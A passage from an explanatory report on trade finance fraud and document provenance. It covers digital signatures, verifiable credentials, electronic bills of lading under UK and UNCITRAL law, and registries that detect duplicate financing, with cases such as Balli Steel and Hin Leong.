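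1. **Hash.** The carrier's software reduces the document to a short number called a hash. Here the hash is the remainder when the weight is divided by 33, which is 19. A real hash depends on every character in the file.
2. **Private key.** The carrier has a private key that it keeps secret, in this case the number 7. It raises the hash to that power and takes the remainder after dividing by 33 again. For 19⁷ the remainder is 13, and this is the signature.
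3. **Public key.** The carrier sends the bank the bill and the signature. The bank also needs the carrier's public key, here the number 3, which anyone may have.
4. **Check.** The bank calculates the hash of the bill it received and gets 19. It then raises the signature to the power of the public key. 13³ is 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19 after division by 33. The two results match, so the signature is valid.

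If a fraudster changes one digit of the weight, to 26,000 kg, the bank calculates a hash of 29. The signature still gives 19, so the check fails. The fraudster can easily work out the new hash but needs the private key to make a signature that matches it.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one. Real keys are hundreds of digits long to make this impractical. A weight of 25,033 kg would also give the same hash, 19, in this example. Real hashes are long enough that two different documents should never share one in practice.

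A valid digital signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the container holds the goods described in it. The bank needs the file itself to check the signature, so it cannot verify a printout or photograph of a signed bill this way.

### Who owns the key and who may use it

Anyone can create a pair of keys and send out the public one in a shipping line's name. To prevent this, a certificate authority checks the applicant's identity and signs a certificate that links the applicant's name to its public key. The bank's software already holds the authority's public key and uses it to check the certificate.

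Certificate authorities check some applicants more thoroughly than others, and some certificates confirm only that the applicant controls a website or email address. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a carrier's web address can therefore obtain a genuine certificate for it. The bank has to check whose name is on the certificate as well as whether the signature is valid.

A company can also sign in its own name with an electronic seal. Seals suit a shipping line that issues thousands of bills automatically, but they do not identify the employee responsible or show that the employee had permission to issue the bill.

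Verifiable credentials can supply that information. A verifiable credential is a signed digital statement about a person or organisation, such as "this person may sign for this company". One version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), builds on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code that identifies a company across countries and databases. According to *Building Trust in Digital Trade* (Campos, 2026), the vLEI lets others check that a person or system has authority to act for an organisation. Campos works for the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees both the LEI and the vLEI.

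According to GLEIF's *Expanding the verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem* (2025), the credential links an organisation, a person and a role. One type covers official roles, such as chief executive. Another covers functional roles, which could include a clerk who signs bills of lading. A bank that receives a bill signed by that clerk can trace the credentials from the clerk to the shipping line, to the firm that issued the line's credential, and to GLEIF. It can also check that nobody has revoked any of them, for instance because the clerk has left. The bank still has to decide whether the clerk's role includes signing this kind of bill.

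Campos writes that consistent identification also helps to reduce duplicate financing. It can do so only indirectly, because banks still have to compare their records. Using the same code for a borrower makes those records easier to match.

The vLEI system is still small, with eight qualified issuers in November 2025, six of them in Asia, and another 17 organisations in the pipeline. The issuer most relevant to commodities is probably TradeGo, a platform for bulk commodity trade, which GLEIF (2025) approved that July. In February 2026 GLEIF signed a memorandum with the trade technology company AEOTrade to explore using vLEIs on electronic bills of lading. Another issuer, Provenant, uses the credentials to verify companies' phone calls, which could help banks worried about synthetic voices.

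### What a missing credential shows

C2PA is a standard for recording the history of a media file. Its "content credentials" contain signed statements about how the file was created and edited. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI attaches them to images from its GPT Image 2.5 generator. If a forger used that generator to make a warehouse receipt and sent the original file, the credential could reveal that the receipt was synthetic.

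A forger can easily avoid the credential, since taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove it. Some generators also hide a watermark in the image itself, but only compatible software can read it. A forger can instead run a model on their own computer, outside the controls of a hosted service.

A valid credential also does not make an image good evidence of a trade. A surveyor's photograph of copper might carry a perfect record of the image's history without showing who owns the copper or whether the surveyor photographed the right stack.

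A missing credential is even less informative, because most genuine documents have none. GLEIF estimates that companies handle only 1–2% of trade documents digitally, and the share with any signed credential is presumably smaller. Suppose that 1% of documents are forged and that no forgery carries a valid signature from its supposed issuer. The strength of a missing signature as evidence of forgery then depends on the share of genuine documents that are signed.

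| Genuine documents that carry a signature | Chance that an unsigned document is forged |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% |
| 13% | 1.15% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 50% |

At today's rates of signing, a missing signature barely changes the odds that a document is forged. It becomes a serious warning only if the issuer signs almost everything. A shipping line could make it one for its own bills by announcing that it will sign every bill from a certain date, even if the rest of the industry does nothing.

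The members of DCSA, an association of container lines, carry 75% of the world's container trade and have made a similar promise to issue all their original bills of lading electronically by 2030. DCSA's *Unlocking Digital Trade* (2025) put the use of electronic bills at 12.8% in November 2025. By then, only four member lines had adopted the association's standard for electronic bills. An electronic bill does not necessarily carry a digital signature, although DCSA publishes a guide to adding one.

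### Checking a bill with its issuer

Some issuers and platforms let anyone with a copy of a bill of lading check it online. In July 2025, IQAX, which runs a platform for electronic bills, added a QR code and a link to each bill (IQAX, 2025). A bank that does not use the platform can follow either to a verification page, upload its copy, and find out whether the bill came from IQAX and who has held title to the goods.

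Whoever makes the document chooses where the QR code leads, so a forger can build a verification page too. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Bills of Lading Internet Fraud Warning* (2012) describes a similar fraud involving two bills of lading for containers of copper supposedly travelling from South America to the Far East. A fake website that appeared to belong to the carrier confirmed that the copper was aboard. When the International Maritime Bureau (IMB) asked the ship's real operator, it quickly replied that the ship was trading elsewhere. A bank should therefore find the verification page through its own records, just as it should find a buyer's telephone number.

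FIATA, the international federation of freight forwarders' associations, runs a more centralised system for bills issued by forwarders. It checks the forwarder's identity, registers the bill with a hash and adds a QR code. Its verification page shows the issuer's name, address and registration number, along with an image of the bill as registered, so a bank can check even a printed copy by comparing it with the image. The page does not confirm that the forwarder received the goods.

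Both attempted frauds that TT Club describes, involving cosmetics and scrap metal, used house bills from outside FIATA's system or that of a national association. A bank that insisted on a registered bill from any forwarder it did not know would have had grounds to reject them without noticing the repeated container numbers. But it would also have turned away many honest forwarders. FIATA counted just over 600 electronic bills in an early presentation, given after pilots in late 2022. The number has probably grown since, but FIATA (2026) says it represents an industry of about 50,000 firms.

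TradeTrust, a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lets companies verify documents from different platforms in the same way. It covers certificates of origin and bills of lading. WCO News' *Scaling digital trade* (2025) reports that TradeTrust has moved from trials to many live transactions. The Chinese food company COFCO, an early user, tried an electronic bill on a shipment to Singapore in 2023 and later adopted paperless procedures more widely.

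IMDA's *Scaling Trusted Digital Trade Ecosystems* (2026) describes the adoption of electronic bills as uneven. A single shipment can involve a forwarder, a carrier, two banks and a customs broker, and until recently they all had to use the same platform. IMDA is now paying platforms and carriers to connect to TradeTrust. Under the conditions described in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA launches TradeTrust Readiness Programme*, each pair has to complete at least three live transactions by March 2027, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

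### The Bureau's checks and its register

A bank with a paper bill can ask the IMB to check it. Writing as its director, Mukundan (2019) said in *The IMB NVOCC Register* that the Bureau verified thousands of bills a week, mainly for banks. Its staff look for confirmation from independent parties, as they did with the copper shipment in 2012. These checks can reveal more than a digital signature would, because the ship's operator knows where the ship was.

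In 2019 the Bureau also launched a register of NVOCCs, the freight companies that issue bills without running ships. A company that joins has to:

- give a physical address and name two directors who take responsibility for its conduct
- sign a code of conduct that is valid for a year
- answer the Bureau's questions about its bills promptly
- keep the main documents behind each bill for three years

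If the company issues a bill with false information or cannot explain a suspicious one, the Bureau records a "strike". Two strikes in a year can lead to removal from the register, unless the company retrains its staff and changes its practices. The register therefore helps a lender check who issued a bill, and gives some information about whether the company's past bills were accurate.

Joining the register is voluntary, and a company that plans to issue false bills has little reason to apply. In GTR's *Role of Gupta-linked shipping agent in Trafigura nickel scandal highlights long-standing problem*, Cuckney describes sign-ups as "slow but steady". As long as many honest companies remain outside the register, a company's absence from it is weak evidence of fraud, just as a missing signature is when many genuine documents are unsigned.

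Membership of a trade network is even weaker evidence. Techies Logistics, which printed duplicate bills for Prateek Gupta's companies, still appeared on the website of WCAworld, a freight forwarders' network, after the judgment against Gupta. Few countries specifically regulate non-vessel-operating common carriers (NVOCCs), though the United States does.

### Valid signatures on deceptive documents

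The hardest cases for provenance are those in which the signature is valid and the document still deceives the lender.

**An authorised agent signs a second set.** If Techies had held a digital credential from the shipping line instead of a supply of its blank bills, it could have signed one bill for Trafigura and another for Yancoal, and both would have passed the check. Agents do not always need a large bribe to do this. The investigator Jonas Rey told GTR that an NVOCC had issued a duplicate bill because a good customer "had asked a favour". Small freight companies may depend on a few customers and find it hard to refuse them.

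A shipping line can reduce this risk by keeping the key itself and making agents request each bill. Its system could then refuse a second request for the same container. But a signature alone cannot provide this protection, which depends on the line's record of the bills it has issued.

As documents become harder to forge, fraudsters may steal credentials instead, according to an article published by ICC. A thief with a carrier's private key could sign a bill of lading for cargo that does not exist. The bank might examine it less carefully than a paper bill because the signature is valid.

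Once the carrier discovers the theft, it can revoke the key, but this does not help a bank that has already paid. Revocation also casts doubt on the carrier's genuine bills unless a reliable timestamp shows that it signed them before the theft. Under the vLEI system, a company can require several people to sign, so that one stolen key is not enough. It can also commit to its next key in advance, which makes it harder for a thief to replace the current one and lock the company out. A simpler defence is for the bank to call the carrier and ask whether it issued the bill.

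**The borrower secretly controls the carrier.** Balli Steel, a British trading company, collapsed in 2013 owing about US$500 million to more than 20 banks. According to the Serious Fraud Office (2023), many of its false documents carried the name of Trans Ocean Navigation, a shipping company whose registered address in the Cayman Islands was an accommodation address. Calling the carrier would not have helped the banks, because Balli presented it as independent but controlled it from its own London offices.

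Balli used the shipping company Trans Ocean for most of its trades, as GTR's *Balli Steel execs get jail time over US$150mn trade finance fraud* explains. Lenders tried to contact Trans Ocean, but Balli's employees told them it could be reached only by fax. In many cases there was no steel, and the supposed seller sent the bank's money back to Balli for a small fee. Five banks lost about US$150 million. The chief executive received six and a half years in prison, and two colleagues more than three years each.

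Digital signatures might have stopped part of this fraud, because Balli also forged signatures on sales contracts. But they would not have exposed Trans Ocean, a real company that could probably have obtained a certificate and signed its own false bills. A valid signature might even have reassured lenders more than a fax did.

The LEI system also records who owns whom, but a borrower that conceals its control of a carrier from its banks may conceal it from the register too. The pattern of trade was a better clue, and Rey advises banks to beware of an obscure NVOCC that they see with only one trader. Rabobank became suspicious of Balli's relationship with Trans Ocean during 2012, but it was still among the banks that lost money.

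### Evidence and liability

Supporters of digital signatures can reply that even in these cases, a signature leaves evidence and identifies someone who may be liable. DCSA lists "non-repudiation" as one purpose of signing transport documents, meaning the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed.

Signatures tied to named employees would have helped in several of the frauds. If each bill for the cargoes that Trafigura and Yancoal both claimed had carried one, the companies could have traced the second set to Techies much sooner. At Hin Leong's shipping company, a personal credential would have made it useless for a manager to disguise her signature. The Serious Fraud Office gathered evidence on Balli from 36 countries, and the sentences came ten years after the company collapsed. A dated record of who signed what could have shortened the investigation, though investigators would still have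 had to prove that the steel did not exist and that the signers knew it.

Evidence may also deter an agent who would do a customer a favour if nobody could trace it. It is less likely to deter the owner of a failing company who expects to repay the banks before anyone looks. The possibility of key theft also weakens the evidence, because a dishonest signer can claim that their key was stolen.

For a lender, the main limit of a signature is that the signer may be unable to cover the loss. If a small freight forwarder signs a false bill for US$20 million of copper, the signature may help the bank win a judgment that the forwarder cannot pay. FIATA now offers an insured version of its electronic bill, developed with the broker Willis Towers Watson and the insurer Tokio Marine HCC. Insurance could cover losses that a small forwarder cannot, but policies often exclude the policyholder's own dishonesty.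 Before relying on such a bill, a bank should check whether the policy covers fraud by the forwarder that issued it.

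## Electronic documents that only one party can control

A digital signature can prove that a carrier issued a bill of lading, but it cannot stop the holder from copying the bill. If a copper producer in Chile emails a signed PDF to a bank in Singapore, the producer still has the file and can email it to a second bank, which will also find that the signature is valid.

When a buyer receives a document of title, the seller must no longer have it. New laws and software reproduce this by recording who controls each electronic document and letting only that party use or transfer it. This prevents a trader from pledging one electronic bill of lading to two banks, but a carrier could still issue two bills for the same copper.

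### Why nobody could possess a file

The *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023), written by DSIT, the UK government's technology department, illustrate the problem with three people. If Alice gives Bob a paper bill of lading, she can no longer give it to Charlie, but if she sends Bob a file, she keeps an identical one that she can also send to Charlie. The notes call this "double spending", a term usually applied to digital currencies.

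English law was a second obstacle, because the right to claim a cargo passes with possession of the bill, and the law held that only physical things could be possessed. An electronic file therefore could not be a document of title, even if software perfectly prevented double spending. Platforms worked around this by having every user agree by contract to treat an electronic transfer as equivalent to a transfer of paper, but these contracts did not generally bind outsiders.

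UNCITRAL at first wanted its Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records, adopted in 2017, to require each record to be unique. It dropped the idea because an absolute guarantee against copying may be technically impossible (UNCITRAL, 2018), and paper does not provide one either. The Model Law instead combines "singularity" and "control". Singularity means the system identifies one record as the one that carries the right to the goods, however many copies exist, and control takes the place of possession.

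### Five tests for an electronic original

The Model Law is a template for national legislation. The UK's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023* draws on it and came into force on 20 September 2023. The Act allows a person to possess an electronic document if a reliable system performs five functions.

| Test | What the system has to do | How paper does it |
|---|---|---|
| Single record | Distinguish the document from any copies | A photocopy usually looks different from the original |
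| Integrity | Protect the document against unauthorised changes | Changes tend to leave marks |
| Exclusive control | Let only one person at a time use or transfer it | Only one person can hand over a sheet of paper |
| Proof of control | Let that person show that they control it | The holder produces the sheet |
| Loss of control | Remove the old holder's control when the document passes to a new one | The old holder no longer has the sheet |

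The Model Law achieves much the same result with fewer tests by treating a transfer of control as equivalent to handing over a paper document.

Under both laws, control depends on who is able to use the document, not who is entitled to. Someone who steals a bank's private key can therefore gain control of a bill, just as a thief can hold stolen paper, and other rules then determine who has the right to the cargo. Several employees can share a key, as long as two of them cannot transfer the bill to different buyers. Reading a document or keeping a copy does not count as control, so a platform can show a bill to a port worker without letting the worker claim the copper.

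Neither law requires anyone to approve a system in advance. In a dispute, a court can consider the system's security, its operating rules, any independent audits and any assessment by a regulator. The law firm Weightmans identifies reliability as a possible area of uncertainty under the Act. The Model Law reduces this uncertainty by also counting a method as reliable if it is shown to have fulfilled its function in the case at hand. The Act has no such clause, which may make it easier for a party that regrets a deal to argue that the system was unreliable and the bill therefore invalid.

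The tests deal directly with integrity and part of uniqueness. Evidence of origin comes mainly from the signature. The tests don't assess whether a document's statements are true, and the Model Law leaves the consequences of a false statement to other laws.

The Act also covers only documents that someone must possess to claim what they are owed, such as bills of lading and some warehouse receipts. A seller does not ordinarily need to possess an invoice to collect a debt, so the Act would not cover the invoices that Hin Leong invented for HSBC.

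### One bill from Chile to Busan

An electronic bill typically has two linked parts. One is text that people can read, such as a PDF giving the quantity, ship and ports. The other is an entry in the system's data, sometimes called a token, that the holder uses to control the bill. Copying the PDF does not copy the entry.

A central registry keeps these entries in a database run by one company, while a distributed ledger keeps them on many computers that have to agree on each change. The bill for the 10,000 tonnes of copper might move through either system as follows.

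| Step | Central registry | Distributed ledger |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier issues the bill | The operator creates an entry and names the producer as the party in control | The carrier creates a token linked to the bill's text and assigns it to the producer's address |
| The producer transfers it to the bank in Chile | The producer logs in and gives the instruction, and the registry replaces its name with the bank's | The producer signs the instruction with its private key, and the computers move the token to the bank's address |
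| The producer tries to transfer it again | The registry refuses, because it now names the bank | The computers refuse, because the token has moved |
| The bank in Chile passes it to the Singapore bank | The registry names the Singapore bank, and the trader can only read the bill | The token moves to the Singapore bank's address, and the trader can only read the bill |
| The trader pays the Singapore bank | The bank transfers control to the trader | The bank sends the token to the trader's address |
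| The trader collects the copper in Busan | The trader surrenders the bill to the carrier, and the registry closes the entry | The trader sends the token to the carrier, which cancels it |

A dishonest employee of a central registry, or a hacker, might be able to change the name on an entry, though the operator could also correct a mistake or freeze a disputed bill. No single company should be able to change an entry on a distributed ledger, but this can make it harder to reverse a transfer made with a stolen key. The Act allows systems in which the operator can exercise control, provided that the operator and the user cannot both do so at the same time.

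An electronic bill can cross the Pacific in minutes and arrive before the ship. The trader then does not need to offer the carrier a letter of indemnity, and the Singapore bank keeps control of the copper until the trader pays. Sellers would also find it harder to justify asking a bank, as Winson did, to accept an indemnity in place of the bill.

### Warehouse receipts and goods on land

The Act covers warehouse receipts but gives an electronic document only the same effect as its paper equivalent. If the receipts that Citibank tried to return to Mercuria had been electronic, English law would still have required the warehouse to acknowledge Mercuria as the party for which it held the metal. Digitisation could make this easier, because a platform could include a request for the warehouse's acknowledgement in each transfer. This would also prevent the warehouse's ownership records from going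 out of date, as Access World's did.

UNCITRAL and UNIDROIT, another intergovernmental body that drafts commercial law, went further in their 2024 Model Law on Warehouse Receipts. It covers paper and electronic receipts in one text and strengthens the rights of good-faith holders. UNCITRAL (2026) does not yet track enactments of this law in its overview of conventions and model laws.

The documents for goods travelling by road, rail or air are generally not negotiable, so a trader cannot sell a trainload of copper in transit by passing on a document. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents* (2025) would change this by creating a document of title for any form of transport or combination of them. The document can be paper or electronic, and the tests for electronic ones closely follow the 2017 Model Law. The convention applies only if the document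 refers to it and either the journey starts or ends in a country that has joined or the operator issues the document in one.

Three of its rules bear on fraud.

- An operator that issues one of these documents must not ask for a second negotiable transport document for the same goods. A freight company that gives the producer a negotiable document, for example, should not obtain a negotiable bill from the shipping line as well. But the convention does not make the second document void if the company breaks the rule.
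- An operator generally cannot dispute its own description of the goods against someone who relied on it in good faith. It can avoid this by stating that it had no reasonable means of checking, which is likely to be common with sealed containers.
- A company can issue the document without carrying the goods itself. The convention may therefore allow small freight companies to issue many new documents of title, and lenders would have to check who those companies are.

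On 26 October 2026, China, Ghana and 24 other countries signed the convention in Accra, according to China Daily's *China, 25 other countries sign UN convention on negotiable cargo documents* (2026). China, which proposed the project, expects it to reduce the cost of overland trade. allAfrica's *Rwanda, 25 Other Countries Sign UN Convention On Cargo Trade* (2026) points out that signing does not bind a country. The convention takes effect 180 days after the tenth country ratifies or otherwise formally joins it, so it cannot be in force before late April 2027.

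### Where the law recognises electronic bills

UNCITRAL lists 13 countries with legislation based on or influenced by the 2017 Model Law. Mauritius's law covers only bills of exchange, so 12 countries have laws that cover bills of lading. Several of the 12 are small economies, such as Kiribati and Belize, and the United Arab Emirates is listed only because of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone.

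| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Adopted the Model Law in 2021 |
| European Union | France, which legislated in 2024, is the only member on the list |
| China | Passed a law in 2025 that draws on the Model Law but covers only bills of lading |
| United States | Not on the list, but state commercial codes have their own rules on control of electronic documents of title |
| India | Not on the list. It replaced its 1856 statute on bills of lading in 2025 without setting out rules for electronic ones |

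A country can recognise electronic bills without appearing on the list. South Korea has its own law, based on a government-designated registry. UNCITRAL warns that laws tied to a particular technology can obstruct cross-border trade, because a bill that satisfies one country's law may not satisfy another's. The copper bill could be valid in London and Singapore but have its validity disputed in Busan.

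Under the Model Law, a court should not reject an electronic record solely because it comes from abroad. This rule applies only in countries that have adopted it, and it does not determine which country's law governs the bill. A bank that wants to rely on an electronic bill therefore needs legal advice on each place where it might have to claim the cargo or sue.

### Why most bills are still on paper

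Ocean carriers issued about 16 million original bills of lading in 2020, more than 99% of them on paper, according to an estimate by the container lines' association DCSA, quoted by DSIT. By November 2025, the electronic share was 12.8%. If the total had not changed, the number of electronic bills would have risen from fewer than 160,000 a year to about 2 million.

These figures do not cover the bulk ships that carry most oil, ore and grain, and comparable figures for bulk cargoes are harder to find. Adoption could be quite different for these cargoes. A few large mining companies that sell directly to steel mills could move much of the iron ore trade to electronic bills, but a cargo of oil may pass through a long chain of traders and banks, all of which have to take part.

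Suppose a bill has to pass through six companies, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to use the chosen platform. The chance that all six can use it is only 26%. If one cannot, the others have to find another platform or go back to paper.

Connecting the platforms would help, but it is difficult to do safely. When a bill moves from one platform to another, the first has to disable its record and the second has to create a new one. If the second acts too early, two live bills exist for a time. If the first disables its record and the second then fails to create one, there may be no live bill. The platforms also have to agree on who pays if a transfer goes wrong.

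Manders (2026), in *Bespoke bank AI reignites digital trade fragmentation concerns*, reports that many platforms have struggled to grow or to communicate with their rivals. Patrick DeVilbiss, who manages a trade finance platform at the technology company CGI, told her that AI will probably worsen the fragmentation because companies can now build specialised applications quickly. He favours a "federated model", in which separate systems exchange data using common standards.

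Liability is another reason for caution. When the UK Act came into force, the group of insurers that covers most shipowners had approved ten electronic bill systems, according to Hill Dickinson. A shipowner using any other system risked being uninsured for some of the resulting claims. The Model Law leaves the parties free to allocate liability by contract, so a bank has to read the platform's terms to learn what it could recover if the system failed. A cap like Access World's €100,000 per receipt would do little for a bank that had lost US$90 million of copper.

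When one party cannot use an electronic bill, the holder can convert it to paper. Under the Act, the paper version must state that it is a conversion, and the electronic version then ceases to have effect. The convention also requires the holder to surrender the electronic version to the operator first.

Converting an electronic bill to paper restores the weaknesses of paper and adds a new one. A fraudster could print an ordinary-looking paper bill without the required statement while the electronic bill remained in force. The conversion would be invalid, but a bank that received the paper might not know the electronic bill existed. If a carrier also issues electronic bills, a bank that accepts its paper bills should ask the carrier whether it has issued an electronic one for the same cargo.

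### Do electronic documents reduce fraud?

The case that electronic documents reduce fraud rests mainly on exclusive control. A July 2026 ICC article argues that having only one authoritative version of a document, under one party's control, can make it harder to use the same document to obtain financing several times, and that electronic records make changes easier to trace. The article also accepts that many trade frauds involve collusion or fictitious transactions, which no single technology can prevent.

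In *What's trending in trade finance fraud?*, Lorna Strong (2026), who teaches law and finance at the London School of Economics, argues that trade fraud has hardly changed in two decades and that digitisation may not reduce it. The patterns she identifies include misrepresentation, false documents, collusion between buyer and seller, and fictitious trades. She cites the Winson and Balli Steel cases along with older ones, such as that of Solo Industries, which built up an almost entirely fictitious business exporting metals from India through Dubai over five years. A large accounting firm audited Solo without raising concerns, and the fraud emerged in 1999 only because the Indian tax authorities were investigating irregularities.

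Strong's cases show that certain kinds of fraud recur. They are weaker evidence about electronic documents, because the older frauds used paper documents and nobody sues over a fraud that a system prevented. Asking what exclusive control would have changed in each fraud is more informative.

| Fraud | Would electronic documents have stopped it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forged receipts for Access World's nickel | Probably | A scan would not have given Kao's companies control of a receipt, so they would have had nothing to transfer |
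| Duplicate bills printed by Techies Logistics | Only if the shipping line kept control of issuing | An agent that could issue one electronic bill might have been able to issue two |
| Winson's claims for oil that was not on the ships | Perhaps | The banks could have insisted on control of the bills, but Hin Leong's group owned the carrier and might have issued them |
| Gupta's stainless steel | No | His companies would have given the carrier the same false description |
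| Balli Steel's invented cargoes | No | Balli secretly controlled the carrier |
| Hin Leong's two fictitious sales | No | HSBC relied on invoices, which are not documents of title |

ICC's article is therefore right about copied and altered documents, and about a borrower who pledges one bill to several banks. The nickel fraud cost ANZ and Natixis hundreds of millions of dollars, so preventing such fraud is a substantial benefit. The benefit depends on lenders refusing to accept paper or scans instead.

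Strong is right about misrepresentation, collusion and fictitious trades, which account for most of the table. Her objection goes too far only where it treats false documents as a single category. Exclusive control does little about a genuine bill that contains a lie, but it makes a forged one much harder to use. She argues that lenders should use digital tools alongside visits and regular reviews of how a customer behaves. Her warning signs include some that would not appear on a paper or electronic bill of lading, such as a borrower that pays high fees without making a profit, or a customer reluctant to change its relationship manager at the bank.

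Electronic bills could also make some frauds faster. Michael Howlett of the International Maritime Bureau told Dann that they will not change the nature of fraud and "in many ways, could accelerate it". If a bill takes a week to reach Singapore by courier, the bank has a week to ask the carrier about it. If it arrives in minutes and the bank pays the same day, a dishonest seller may have the money before anyone has checked. A bank can avoid this by making the same enquiries as before, though it then loses some of the speed.

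### Two electronic bills for one cargo

Suppose the carrier's agent in Chile issues a bill for the 10,000 tonnes of copper on one platform, and the trader pledges the bill to a bank for a loan of US$81 million. The agent then issues another bill for the same copper on a second platform, and the trader pledges that one to a different bank for another US$81 million. The banks have lent US$162 million against copper worth US$90 million.

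Each bank can verify the agent's signature, confirm that nobody has altered its bill and establish that it alone controls the record. If either bank sends a surveyor, the surveyor will find 10,000 tonnes of copper. These checks all give correct results, but neither bank learns about the other from them.

The Model Law was drafted to prevent two parties from claiming performance of the same obligation. It does not rely on exclusive control alone, because someone can have exclusive control of one record when there are several. A lawyer might argue that the second bill fails the test of singularity, since the first was already the record that carried the right to the copper. But each platform can identify and protect only the records it holds. The UK Act requires a system to distinguish a document from its copies, but the second bill is a separate document describing the same copper, rather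 than a copy.

In Busan, the carrier can deliver the copper to only one of the banks. The other bank may be able to sue the carrier, which would be liable for its agent's actions if the agent had authority to issue bills. Even then, the bank could recover no more than the carrier can pay.

To expose the fraud, the two platforms would have to compare the cargoes that their bills describe. Allowing bills to move between the platforms would not necessarily expose it, because neither bill needs to move. The platforms could not simply reject a second bill for the same ship, since carriers often split a bulk cargo into several bills. They would need to add up the quantities on the bills and compare the total with what the ship had loaded. For a cargo of 10,000 tonnes, five bills for 2,000 tonnes each would be fine, but two for 10,000 tonnes each would not. The platforms would still miss any paper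 bills.

The carrier is better placed to prevent the fraud, because it can make its agents issue every bill through its own system, whichever platform they use. A bank can also ask the carrier's head office whether anyone has issued another paper or electronic bill for any of the same goods. If the carrier itself is dishonest, nobody will discover the duplicate before delivery unless somebody compares what the two banks have financed.

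## Registries that detect double financing

Two banks that have lent against the same copper could discover the overlap by comparing their loans, but neither wants to show a rival its customers' business. A registry can make the comparison for them. India's lenders have had one since 2018 and Singapore's since 2023. Both are still running, but their operators do not appear to have published how many frauds the registries have detected.

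### Title, notice and comparison

Three kinds of registry deal with competing claims, and they record different things.

| Type | What it records | What a lender learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Title registry | Who has the right to particular goods | Whether the borrower is the registered holder |
| Notice register | Which lenders claim security over a borrower's assets | Whom to ask before lending |
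| Comparison registry | Which trades borrowers have asked lenders to finance | Whether another lender has seen the same trade |

Electronic bills of lading depend on title registries, and warehouse receipts can use them too. The London Metal Exchange developed LMEshield, a central electronic register of commodity receipts. Bermingham reported in 2017 that few people used it, though the exchange was working on pilots with the Chinese authorities.

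China now has a company that registers warehouse receipts, Shanghai Commodity Warehouse Receipt Registration (NCWR). Its managers said in May 2026 that the Yangtze River Delta, a centre of commodity production and storage, was a priority for the year, according to China Daily's *Warehouse receipts are reshaping China's commodity trade* (2026). A complete register would have made it hard to pledge one stack of metal at Qingdao to three banks, if the warehouses had registered each stack only once and every lender had checked the register. There seem to be no public figures for how many lenders consult NCWR or how many double pledges it has exposed.

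Notice registers are older and much more general. In the United States, a lender files a short public notice that names the borrower and describes the collateral, and the first lender to file is usually repaid first. Nobody checks that the collateral exists. The description can be as broad as "all inventory", so a second bank may not learn whether a particular 10,000 tonnes of copper is already pledged. Some commodity finance never appears in such a register. In England, for instance, a bank can normally take a pledge by holding the bills of lading, or buy metal under a repurchase deal, without registering anything.

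A comparison registry is useful because it can cover invoices as easily as cargoes, and lenders can check it before they pay. It does not determine who owns the goods or who gets paid first.

### How lenders compare loans without showing them

Suppose a trader asks a bank to finance invoice 1047, dated 3 March 2026, for US$5 million of iron ore sold to a steel mill.

1. The bank's software takes a few fields from the invoice and puts them in a standard format. "US$5,000,000.00" and "USD 5m" both become 5000000, and the date becomes 20260303. Names are harder, because one bank may write "Ltd" and another "Limited", so a company code works better.
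2. The software joins the fields into one line and calculates a hash, the same kind of short number that digital signatures use. Identical lines always give identical hashes, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the line.
3. The registry compares the hash with those it already holds.
4. If it finds a match, it alerts the bank, which then has to find out why.

The bank never sends the registry a readable invoice, but hashing alone does not guarantee secrecy. A rival that already knew the seller, the buyer and the amount would only have to guess the date and a four-digit invoice number. A laptop could hash all 3.65 million combinations for one year in seconds, and the rival could compare the results with any hashes it had obtained. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation and limiting how many searches each member makes.

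The timing of the search also matters. In Singapore, banks are supposed to search when they receive a customer's application, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), so an alert can arrive before the bank releases the money. RXIL, an Indian platform, originally checked in two stages. According to The Paypers' *Blockchain solution to prevent trade finance fraud goes live in India*, it searched its own books when a seller uploaded an invoice, and the other platforms' records once a lender's bid had succeeded.

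A lender should also search its own records for duplicates. Swift, the bank messaging network, describes a service that checks for them both within one lender's records and across those of several lenders. ANZ, which was exposed to both the original and the forged nickel receipts, might have benefited from an internal check.

### Singapore's Trade Finance Registry

Singapore's banks began planning their registry in October 2020, a few months after Hin Leong collapsed. DBS and Standard Chartered led a group of 12 other banks, according to The Star's *Digital registry in Singapore to prevent trade fraud* (2020). The registry went live in June 2023. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *ABS launches Trade Finance Registry to counter trade finance fraud* (2023) names 38 participating banks, including ANZ, Natixis, HSBC and others that had lost money in the cases above. The association owns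 the registry, and a payments company runs it.

By late 2025 the registry had more than 40 participants. Sriram Muthukrishnan of DBS called it a "huge success" and said it had highlighted "a number of cases" of potential duplicate financing, but did not say how many. DBS helped to found the registry, so he is not a neutral judge. Global Trade Review interviewed him for *Singapore’s anti-fraud trade registry eyes expansion*, which also cites people in the market who said that banks submitted relatively few transactions and that some large lenders did not use the registry routinely.

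This is hard to reconcile with the association's own statement that participating banks must search. Part of the explanation may be that the requirement applies only to transactions above a minimum size. A borrower who learned the minimum could keep each invoice just below it, as in the 2005 scam.

The participants named at launch are all banks, so the registry cannot compare invoices that a borrower sells to funds and invoice finance platforms, as Radiant World did.

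### India's platforms and the link with Swift

India has five licensed platforms where small companies auction approved invoices, owed by larger customers, to banks and other financiers. In March 2018, the fraud prevention company MonetaGo built a system that let three of them compare invoices. In MonetaGo (2022), the company's founder explains that the platforms needed to know whether a competitor had already financed an invoice but wanted to keep their customers' details private. All five now use the service. The newest, run by KredX, announced that it was joining in August 2025, according to MonetaGo (2025).

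MonetaGo's original system ran on a blockchain. In May 2024 the company replaced the blockchain with confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it. Trade Treasury Payments' *MonetaGo and TReDS’s role in India’s factoring industry*, which largely gives MonetaGo's own account, attributes the move to the blockchain's cost, delays and limited capacity. Lenders need a shared list they trust, and a blockchain is only one way to keep it.

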